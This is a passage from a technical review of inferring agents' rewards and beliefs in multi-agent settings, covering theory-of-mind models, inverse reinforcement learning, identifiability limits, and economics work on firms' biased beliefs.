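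Some goals refer to other agents' goals. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, gave agent $j$ a reward that includes agent $i$'s:

$$R_j=\rho\,\mathbb{E}[R_i]-c_j,$$

where $c_j$ is the cost of $j$'s own action. If $\rho$ is positive, $j$ wants to help $i$, and if it is negative, $j$ wants to hinder $i$. For example, an agent that spends 3 to raise the other's expected reward by 2 must have a $\rho$ of at least 1.5, if it acts optimally. The formula links the two agents' rewards, which equilibrium alone doesn't do, much like the angle that Schwarting and colleagues fitted to drivers.

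Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults short animations of a small agent and a large one in a maze with a flower and a tree. The small agent wanted to reach one of these objects, and about 40% of its moves failed. The large agent could push the small one and move a boulder. Their model had to infer both agents' goals together, since pushing the small agent towards the flower is only helpful if it wants to go there.

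Ullman and colleagues compared inverse planning with a model based on ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents. They fitted the cues' weights to the participants' answers. The overall correlations with human judgements were similar, at 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cue model. But for telling helping from hindering, the correlation was 0.73 for inverse planning and 0.44 for the cue model. The cue model also transferred badly to new situations. When they fitted it to scenes without a moving boulder and tested it on scenes with one, the correlation was 0.42.

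The inverse-planning model's judgments sometimes differed from people's. In one scene, the large agent pushed the small one a single step towards the flower and then left. People saw this as help, but the model didn't classify it that way because the small agent was nearly at the flower and the push was hardly worth the effort. Ullman and colleagues also point out that people help others with goals they don't expect them to achieve, which their formula can't explain.

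With three or more agents, an observer may also want to know which of them are cooperating. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, inferred this in a stag hunt on a grid. Three hunters could each catch a hare for 1 point, or two or more could corner a stag and split 20 points. The observer knew these rewards but not which hunters were working together. In the model, members of a team find the joint plan with the highest total reward and each play their part, while a hunter outside the team plays a best response to what it expects the others to do. The observer then updates the probability of each possible grouping with Bayes' rule.

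In nine scenes, 37 people judged which pairs were cooperating. A single move was often enough to settle both their judgments and the model's inferences. Both changed when one hunter seemed to be joining another to corner a stag but turned back for a hare. People were slower and less confident than the model overall, though in one scene they recognised a team sooner, perhaps because they expect cooperation. The model's predictions of the next move correlated with people's at above 0.7, and it did better than a level-k model without joint planning.

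Shum and colleagues did not compare the model with a simple rule such as "hunters who approach the same stag are a team". They acknowledge that in all their scenes, teamwork meant moving to the same place, so such a rule might have done well. The method also needs much more computation as groups grow. Three hunters can be divided into teams in five ways, counting a lone hunter as a team of one, but ten hunters can be divided in 115,975 ways.

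### Inferring rewards and beliefs from one record

All these models choose among a few possible goals or relationships. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) uses a similar short list to infer numerical reward weights for teammates who may not know one another's goals.

The observer writes down a few candidate reward profiles, such as "cares only about the task" or "cares only about helping", each of which implies a policy. At every step of the record, the observer uses Bayes' rule to update a belief about which profile describes each agent, as Tian and colleagues did for levels of reasoning. The observer uses this belief as a proxy for what the agent's teammates would have concluded from watching it up to that point.

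The second stage infers each agent's own reward by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. For example, to infer the Medic's reward in a rescue team, the observer guesses the Medic's reward weights and simulates the task. The simulated teammate follows a mix of the profiles, weighted by the belief at that step. The observer then compares how often the simulated and recorded Medics searched, waited and so on. If the recorded Medic searched more, the observer raises the weight on searching. The observer repeats this process until the weights settle, then does the same for the next agent.

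Wu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated agents, a Medic and an Explorer, who had to find and evacuate victims on a grid. Only the Medic could treat victims and call for help, and both agents had to be in the same place to evacuate anyone. The record contained 16 runs of 25 steps each. In the main test, the agents knew each other's rewards, but the method didn't assume this.

The researchers tried four sets of beliefs about the teammate. In the first, the observer used the teammate's true reward, and in the second, the exact opposite of that reward. In the third, the observer updated its beliefs over the true reward, the opposite reward and random behaviour. The fourth set left out the true reward and contained random behaviour, a task profile and a social profile. The table omits the opposite-reward case, in which the weights never settled, and two of the Medic's smaller weights.

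| Agent and what it values | True weight | Teammate's reward known | True reward on the list | True reward not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic: evacuating | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Medic: treating victims | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Medic: searching | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Medic: waiting | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Explorer: going to a caller | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
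| Explorer: searching | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Explorer: evacuating | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

Only the Medic's weights in the last two columns are very close to those inferred with the teammate's reward known, although Wu and colleagues describe both agents' weights this way. The Explorer's weight on going to a caller ranges from 0.01 to 0.62. The Medic's inferred weights are also far from the true ones in every column. The true weight on evacuating is 21 times the weight on waiting, but the inferred weights are about equal. The Medic often had to wait for the Explorer to arrive, and the method seems to have wrongly inferred that the Medic valued waiting. This happened even when the observer knew the teammate's reward, so wrong beliefs about the teammate can't be the main cause.

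The method reproduced behaviour much better. Wu and colleagues summed the differences between simulated and recorded behaviour across all features, such as the number of searches. For the Medic, the total was 4.5 with the true reward missing from the list and 7.5 with it included. Running the true rewards again with new random draws gave 2.4, and the opposite rewards gave 30.6. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the difference between 4.5 and 7.5 could be due to chance.

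In a further test, the agents actually started out unsure of each other's rewards and learned about them as they played. The totals were 2.6 for both the Medic and the Explorer. The method was built for this case, and the result supports the claim that it can imitate teammates who are still learning each other's rewards. Wu and colleagues report only behaviour for this test, so we can't tell whether the inferred weights were any closer to the true ones.

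### What a short list costs

The list of candidates makes the problem manageable. With three profiles, the observer computes three policies for each agent and updates three probabilities at each step. The observer does not need to search for an equilibrium and can infer the agents' rewards in parallel.

Bayes' rule can only move probability between the candidate profiles on the observer's list. Suppose a teammate answers half of all calls for help, and the list contains only a helpful profile that answers 70% and a task-focused one that answers 20%. After 50 calls, 25 of them answered, the probability of the helpful profile has risen from 50% to 99.9%. The observer is almost certain of a profile whose response rate is 20 percentage points too high, and more data at the same response rate would increase this confidence.

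An error of this kind affects the reward inferred for the other agent. The test with opposite rewards is an extreme case. Each evacuation needs both agents, so a simulated Medic that expects the Explorer to avoid evacuations can't reproduce the ones in the record, whatever weights the observer gives it.

The test without the true reward still depended on it, because Wu and colleagues made the task and social profiles by setting some of the true weights to zero. Someone studying real rescuers would not have those weights. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies heavily on the initial list, and suggest adding the inferred rewards to it and repeating the process until nothing changes. At that point each agent would be responding to rewards inferred for the others, so the observer would again be looking for something like an equilibrium.

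The beliefs are also only a guess at what the teammates thought, because they assume an ideal Bayesian who considered exactly these profiles and observed everything. Real teammates may have started with different expectations or missed some of what happened.

### Cooperating with those who seem cooperative

Beliefs about others can also determine how much an agent cares about them. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, studied an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator, whose utility is

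$$U_i=R_i+\sum_{j\ne i}B_{ij}\,R_j,$$

where $R_i$ is its own payoff and $B_{ij}$ is its belief that agent $j$ is a Reciprocator too. So it cares about others to the extent that it thinks they follow the same rule.

Suppose Alice and Bob are Reciprocators who take turns deciding whether to give up 1 to give the other 3. Each initially believes there is a 50% chance that the other is a Reciprocator, a 25% chance that they are selfish and a 25% chance that they are unconditionally generous. Each action goes wrong 5% of the time. Giving is worthwhile if $3B>1$, so both intend to give.

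If Alice moves first and keeps the money, Bob's belief that Alice is a Reciprocator falls to 9%, and he stops giving. But suppose Bob moves first and keeps his money by mistake. Alice thinks Bob is probably selfish, so she keeps hers. Bob knows that a Reciprocator would do this after he kept his money, so his belief that she is one rises to 66%. He gives on his next turn, which brings Alice's belief about him back to 50%, and she gives too. Alice kept her money in both cases, and Bob could interpret this correctly only by considering what she believed about him.

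Agents that infer one another's goals seem to need the nested beliefs that make interactive POMDPs so hard to solve. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid these by having agents assume that everyone involved saw the same events. Each agent can then take the others to believe whatever any onlooker would conclude from those events, so it doesn't have to compute a hierarchy of beliefs.

In simulated populations where successful types spread, each interaction was a new game with randomly chosen costs and benefits. When pairs met for three or more rounds, Reciprocators became the most common type, ahead of selfish and unconditionally generous agents. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Reciprocators also beat well-known rules such as tit-for-tat in most settings. Those rules stopped sustaining cooperation once more than about 10% of actions went wrong, while Reciprocators could sustain it at error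 rates two to three times as high.

Assuming that everyone saw the same events makes cooperation vulnerable to observation errors. When agents met only once and relied on watching others, cooperation survived even if over 20% of actions went wrong, but selfish agents took over if at least 7.5% of observations were wrong. Observation errors lead agents to form different opinions of the same agent without realising it.

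The Reciprocators also had an easy inference problem, because their prior covered every type in the population. The simulations therefore don't show what would happen if they met a type outside that prior. Reciprocators are themselves hard for an outside observer to model. Bob's utility function never changes, but his weight on Alice's payoff can fall from 0.5 to 0.09 after one move, and a method that fits one constant weight would miss that change.

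### Language models

In the models above, a researcher must specify the states, actions and possible goals by hand. Language models may be able to extract these from ordinary text and video. *MuMA-ToM* (2024) introduced a test in which two agents interact in a simulated home, and a model answers questions about their social intentions and what each believes about the other's mental state. It also introduced LIMP, a method that combines language models with inverse planning for several agents. LIMP builds on a single-agent method that turns video and text into symbols, then uses a language model and Bayesian inverse planning to reason about them.

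*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) raises the problem that deep-learning systems can pass theory-of-mind tests by using shortcuts. Keeping the explicit planning step may help with this. The visual cues in Ullman and colleagues' experiment were such a shortcut, and they stopped working when a boulder moved.

The tests are still narrow. According to *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), MuMA-ToM covers only three social goals and two agents, and the field relies too much on synthetic household videos. *SoMi-ToM* (2025) extends testing to groups of several agents, seen from multiple perspectives. A model that correctly picks "helping" from three social goals has solved a problem like Ullman and colleagues', but it hasn't estimated how much the helper cares. An observer would need that estimate to predict when the helper will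 stop.

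## Separating what agents want from how they reason

Wu and colleagues could infer rewards and beliefs from one record only because they began with a short list of ways the teammates might behave. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer needs such assumptions even with a single agent and unlimited data.

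A reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward into a policy, together describe an agent. The planner covers everything about how the agent pursues its goals, including its biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$. For every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$, some planner turns $R$ into $\pi$. The proof is trivial, since one such planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

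Suppose a driver always stops for pedestrians. The driver may care about pedestrians and plan well. The driver may also want nothing and stop out of habit, or want to hit pedestrians but plan so badly that the driver always does the opposite.

Watching the driver in more places doesn't rule out the strange explanations. If the state includes a description of the place, the driver's behaviour everywhere is one larger policy, and the same theorem applies to it. Potential shaping is a milder problem, because an observer who knows how the agent plans can resolve it by watching the agent in different environments.

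### Why simplicity doesn't help

Choosing the simplest planner and reward that fit an agent's behaviour may not reveal what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra lines of code turn the policy into a pair that fits. One such pair combines a reward of zero with a planner that always outputs the policy. Another combines a reward of 1 for each action the agent takes and 0 for any other with a planner that maximises immediate reward. These pairs are therefore among the simplest, although they contain no information about the agent's goals beyond its recorded actions.

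Preferring simpler explanations can't settle the sign of the reward either. If we negate the reward in any explanation and the planner negates it again before planning, the policy stays the same and the program grows by only a few symbols.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any realistic account of human behaviour is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify details such as how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The formal results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language with a one-symbol name for the true explanation. However, the problem with the sign doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the true explanation were the simplest, its mirror image would be almost as simple.

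People can still judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a fairly small set would be enough to infer the rest from data.

### Sensible agents with unknown beliefs

An obvious assumption is that agents respond sensibly to what they expect. This rules out a driver who always does the opposite of what they want. In a game, however, many combinations of reward and planner can still explain the same behavior, because the planner, which maps an agent's reward to its behavior, includes the agent's beliefs about the other agents.

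Suppose an agent follows the logit rule with a noise parameter of 1 and plays A 77% of the time. Let $b$ be its belief about how likely its partner is to play A. With $d$ and $e$ as the gains from matching on A and on B, the logit formula gives

$$b\,d-(1-b)\,e=\ln\frac{0.77}{0.23}\approx1.2.$$

The agent may gain 2 from matching its partner on either action and believe that the partner plays A with probability 0.8. It may instead gain 4 from matching and believe that this probability is 0.65. Or it may lose 2 from matching and believe that the probability is 0.2, in which case it plays A to avoid matching. The agent is rational in all three cases, and an observer could not tell them apart even after a thousand more rounds of the same play.

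Assuming sensible responses rules out some rewards, so the theorem's conclusion that any reward is possible no longer holds. If $d=e$, the gain or loss from matching must be at least 1.2, because no belief could make a weaker preference produce 77% play. This excludes a reward of zero, but the sign of the preference is still unknown.

An equilibrium model removes the remaining ambiguity by setting $b$ to the partner's actual frequency. Economists call the general form of this assumption rational expectations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that if the assumption is false, the inferred rewards can be wrong even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. Suppose the partner plays A 80% of the time but the agent expects 20%. An agent who wants to differ will then tend to play A, and an observer who assumes equilibrium will conclude that the agent wants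 to match.

### Which wrong assumptions do the most damage

Skalse and Abate argue that nobody will ever have a perfectly accurate model of human behaviour, so the standard models may cause systematic errors on real data. It therefore helps to know which modelling mistakes matter. Their *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a single-agent inference to tolerate a mistake in the assumed model of behaviour. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) extends the analysis and covers optimal behaviour, logit choice, maximum causal entropy and a much wider class of models.

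In the matching example, assuming the wrong noise parameter only rescales the inferred gains, so the observer can still tell whether the agent wants to match. But an observer who is wrong about what the agent believes can reach the opposite conclusion, as with the agent who expects 20%.

Wrong assumptions about an agent's patience can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose an agent takes a reward of 1 now instead of a reward of 10 five steps later, because its discount factor is 0.5 and the later reward is worth 0.31 to it now. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would conclude that the later reward is less than 1.7.

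One remedy is to learn the model of behaviour from tasks where the rewards are known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting such examples and training a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour. In a game, an observer could pay people to play for known amounts of money, learn how they form expectations, and apply the result to games where their rewards are unknown. This separates what people want from how they reason only if they reason the same way in both settings. Zhu and colleagues found that people make noisier choices in more complex games, which is a reason to doubt that they do.

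### A second partner

The observer can also change what the agent expects. Suppose the agent first plays with a partner it knows chooses A half the time, and the agent also plays A half the time. The logit formula gives $0.5d-0.5e=0$, so $d=e$. The agent then plays with a partner it knows chooses A 80% of the time, and the agent plays A 77% of the time. Now $0.8d-0.2e=1.2$, and since $d=e$, both are 2.

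This works only if the observer knows what the agent believes about each partner. Otherwise, each new partner adds an unknown as well as an equation. If the agent thought that the second partner chose A only 65% of the time, the same behaviour would imply a gain of 4. The observer could use computer partners and tell the agent how they play, but the agent has to believe the observer. The agent must also have the same rewards with both partners, which may be false if it cares about one of them, or about people but not computers.

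The partners must also behave differently enough for the observer to estimate $d$ precisely. With 100 rounds against each partner, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.4. If the second partner chose A 55% of the time instead of 80%, the standard error would be about 2.7, too large for the observer to be confident of the sign of $d$.

### Firms that misjudge their rivals

Economists can sometimes observe a variable that affects only a rival's costs or revenues. If a firm changes its behaviour when this variable changes, its beliefs about the rival must have changed. *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition* (Aguirregabiria, 2020) shows what an observer can learn from this. With two firms and two actions, each situation gives one equation with three unknowns: the firm's belief about what its rival will do, and its gain from choosing one action over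 the other under each of the rival's two actions.

Now suppose the observer sees the firm at three values of the rival's variable. Write $b_1,b_2,b_3$ for the firm's beliefs and $Q_1,Q_2,Q_3$ for its average advantage from one action over the other, which the observer calculates from its choice frequencies. The firm's own profit function is the same in all three cases and cancels out:

$$\frac{b_1-b_2}{b_1-b_3}=\frac{Q_1-Q_2}{Q_1-Q_3}.$$

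The observer can compare this ratio with the same ratio for the partners' actual behaviour. In the matching game, suppose three partners choose A 50%, 80% and 90% of the time. The ratio of the actual changes is $0.3/0.4=0.75$. An agent with correct beliefs and a gain of 2 would play A 50%, 77% and 83% of the time, and the changes in its log-odds would have the same ratio. If the agent instead played A 77% of the time with both of the last two partners, the ratio would be 1, and the observer could reject the assumption that the agent predicts its partners correctly.

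An agent can pass the test with incorrect beliefs. An agent who gains 4 by matching and expects 50%, 65% and 70% behaves identically and passes, as does one who loses 2 by matching and expects 50%, 20% and 10%. The ratio detects uneven errors, but it doesn't detect when an agent consistently underestimates the differences between partners or gets them backwards.

*Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games When Players' Beliefs Are Not in Equilibrium* (Aguirregabiria and Magesan, 2020) proves that knowing the beliefs at two values of the rival's variable is enough to recover all the other beliefs and the useful parts of the payoffs. In the matching game, the observer can find $d=e=2$ from the agent's play with two partners about whom its beliefs are known, then use its play with a third partner to infer its belief about that partner. If the agent plays A 60% of the time, it must expect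 the third partner to choose A about 60% of the time, even if that partner actually does so 90% of the time.

Aguirregabiria and Magesan applied the method to a dynamic game in which retail chains decide where to open stores. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) identifies the chains as McDonald's and Burger King in the UK. The variable that affects only the rival is its network of stores in the previous year. That network affects the rival's costs of having stores there this year, but it doesn't directly affect the other chain's profit, which depends on where the rival has stores now. Aguirregabiria and Magesan assume that each chain has correct beliefs in markets close to its rival's existing stores, and they leave its beliefs about more distant markets unrestricted.

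They found significant evidence of biased beliefs, which the 2021 survey attributes to Burger King. When they assumed that the firms' beliefs were correct anyway, the estimated effect of competition on profits was much closer to zero. We would expect this if a firm underestimates how much its rival's behaviour varies. Similarly, in the matching game, an agent with a gain of 4 who notices only half of each difference between partners seems to have a gain of 2.

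The result depends on the assumption that the chains' beliefs about nearby markets are correct. This is plausible, since a firm probably knows more about its rival where the rival already operates, but if those beliefs were wrong, the error would affect the estimated profits and every belief inferred from them.

A dynamic game also restricts which variables the observer can use. A rival's wage bill affects only the rival's current profit, but this year's wages help to predict next year's. A firm may react to this year's wages because of what they imply about the future, so its reaction reflects more than its belief about the rival's current action. The rival's store network from last year avoids this problem, because the rival's decision this year completely determines the network it starts with next year. Even with such a variable, Aguirregabiria shows how to identify only beliefs about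 the rival's current action, not its future ones.

Researchers can create the necessary variation in a laboratory. Aguirregabiria and Xie (2016), in *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data*, propose changing one player's payoffs while keeping the other's fixed. They applied their method to data from two earlier experiments. In a game where one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, players correctly predicted how their opponents would respond to new payoffs. In a coordination game, players expected too much coordination when it was difficult and too little when it was easy. Separating beliefs from rewards completely again required two further assumptions, such as correct beliefs in two of the games.

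Aguirregabiria and Xie cite evidence that asking players what they expect can change how they play, and that their answers often don't match the beliefs implied by their actions.

If the rewards are known, the observer can solve for the agents' beliefs directly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of professional tennis players that assumes servers want to win and infers how they think different serves affect their chances. This works well for tennis, but it requires knowing the rewards in advance, and inverse reinforcement learning is supposed to infer them.

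### Changing the environment

Changing the consequences of actions can separate rewards that differ by potential shaping. In the earlier example, one driver gets a reward of 1 for crossing, and another gets 0 for crossing but −0.1 for each second of waiting. With a discount factor of 0.9, both go if the chance that the other car goes is below about 6%. With a discount factor of 0.5, the driver rewarded for crossing goes if the chance is below 8.4%, while the driver penalized for waiting goes only if it is below 1.8%.

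Rolland, Viano and colleagues, in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple test of whether two environments are different enough to identify a single agent's reward. The agent follows the logit rule with an entropy bonus, and its reward is the same in both environments. For each environment, the inversion formula writes the reward in terms of the observed policy and unknown state values. Setting the two expressions equal gives one equation for each state and action, with $2|S|$ unknown values. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if

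$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1,$$

where $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$ are the transition tables for action $a$ in the two environments. The missing 1 is the constant that no behaviour can reveal. The observer can check the condition before recording anything, because it depends only on the environments. In a grid with 100 states, changing how often moves went astray from 20% to 40% was enough to recover the reward.

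The condition fails if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward then can't be identified up to a constant, no matter how many environments are used. For example, an agent that can't influence the weather behaves the same whether or not it likes rain.

An observer who cannot identify the reward may still be able to predict behaviour. Rolland and colleagues could not identify the reward in a grid with wind, but after observing the agent under four different wind distributions, they could predict its behaviour under any other. In a model of a firm's investment, random productivity shocks prevented identification, which required a matrix of rank 799 when the actual rank was 552. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, they could identify it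 exactly.

These results only partly carry over to games. If the other agents keep the same policies while the environment changes, the observer can apply the test to agent $i$'s induced single-agent problem and identify its averaged reward $\bar r_i$. But real agents usually adapt. If a road becomes icy, driver 2 will also drive differently, which changes driver 1's averaged reward. This violates the assumption that the reward is the same in both environments, even if driver 1's underlying preferences haven't changed. And if the others don't react to anything the agent does, the observer can't learn whether the agent likes what they do, much as the mediator in the prisoner's dilemma couldn't.

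The agents must also understand the new environment. A driver who hasn't noticed the ice still drives as if the road were clear, so the problem of unknown beliefs returns.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that automatically chooses the environments in which to observe a single agent. The method first observes the agent in the available environments in turn. It then repeatedly estimates the reward and selects the environment that should add the most information. This reduces the number of observations needed, but only works if someone can place the agent in the chosen environment.

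### Paying the agents

Payments can also change an agent's incentives, and they put its reward on a known scale. But paying only the agent doesn't reveal what it believes. The table shows how the agents who play A 77% of the time would respond to a payment of 1.2 for playing B, and to seeing that their partner now always plays A.

| Gain from matching | Belief that the partner plays A | Plays A when paid 1.2 for B | Plays A when the partner always does |
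|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 50% | 88% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 50% | 98% |
| −2 | 0.20 | 50% | 12% |

The payment only confirms that each agent values A at 1.2 more than B on average, given its belief. The observer has to control the partner to separate the explanations.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, separate what agents want from how they reason when the agents repeatedly play a one-shot game. A principal watches the agents, pays them for particular actions and sends them private signals. The researchers assume no-regret learning separately for each signal, rather than assuming that the agents know how their partners play. The agents can therefore start with wrong beliefs, as long as they learn from the results.

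With one agent, the principal could raise the payment for a less attractive action until the agent switched. But learning agents react slowly, and their past rewards affect what they do now. An agent that has done much better than any fixed action would have can play badly for a long time before it has any regret. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust the payments a little in every round:

$$p^{t+1}=\Pi\big(p^t-\eta\,x^t\big),$$

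where $p^t$ lists the payments for each action, $x^t$ lists the agent's action probabilities, and $\eta$ is a small step size. $\Pi$ keeps each payment between 0 and 2 and the average across actions at 1. The payment for an action falls when the agent plays it and rises when it doesn't, until no action is better than the others. If A is worth 0.6 more than B, the payments average about 0.7 for A and 1.3 for B, and the principal can read the difference of 0.6 from them.

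When there are several agents, the principal studies them one at a time. It signals to each of the others which action to play and pays them 2 for obeying, which is more than they could gain by disobeying if all rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the matching game, it would fix the partner at A to learn $d$ and then at B to learn $e$. The principal gives the agent under study a special signal so that regret from rounds when that agent was only following instructions doesn't interfere.

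For $n$ agents with $m$ actions each and $M$ joint actions, learning every reward difference to within $\varepsilon$ takes at most on the order of

$$\frac{nm^3M^3+n^4m^4M^2C^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds, if each agent's total regret after $T$ rounds is at most $C\sqrt T$. For two agents with two actions, $C=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about half a million rounds, before constants. Zhang and colleagues' lower bound for the same case is only about 25 rounds, so a much faster method may exist. The principal also pays in nearly every round. They prove that in some games the total payment must grow at least as fast as the number of rounds needed to learn a game with one agent fewer.

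Their lower bound also shows how Armstrong and Mindermann's problem shrinks under the no-regret assumption. An agent may play as if its rewards were slightly different, as long as its total regret stays within the limit. The principal can't distinguish this agent from one that really has those rewards. After $T$ rounds, the uncertainty about each reward is at least $C/(2\sqrt T)$. It disappears only as $T$ approaches infinity, because the agents' allowed mistakes then become negligible on average.

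The assumption also excludes deception. An agent that expected the principal to use its estimates later, for example to decide how much to pay the agent, might pretend to dislike an action it likes. If it kept pretending, its regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, which the assumption doesn't allow, but real firms might consider the deception worthwhile. The principal also still learns nothing about the nonstrategic component of the rewards, so it can't tell the prisoner's dilemma from the version where cooperation makes both agents worse off.

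Newer work tries to extend such experiments or make them more efficient. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) considers a mediator who learns an unknown game and steers agents that have incomplete information. In *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026), the principal moves the agents towards the best outcome for the group while still learning what they want. This requires the game to satisfy a convexity condition, but it reduces the need to keep changing incentives just to collect data.

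An observer who can't pay the agents may be able to use recommendations instead. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) studies a moderator who recommends actions and learns from how the agents respond. A recommendation can change what an agent expects its partner to do. If an agent in the matching game switches from B to A when the chance that its partner plays A rises above one third, matching on A is worth twice as much to it as matching on B. The moderator learns this ratio, but not how much either match is worth in money. The method also relies on the agent trusting the recommendations and its partner following them.
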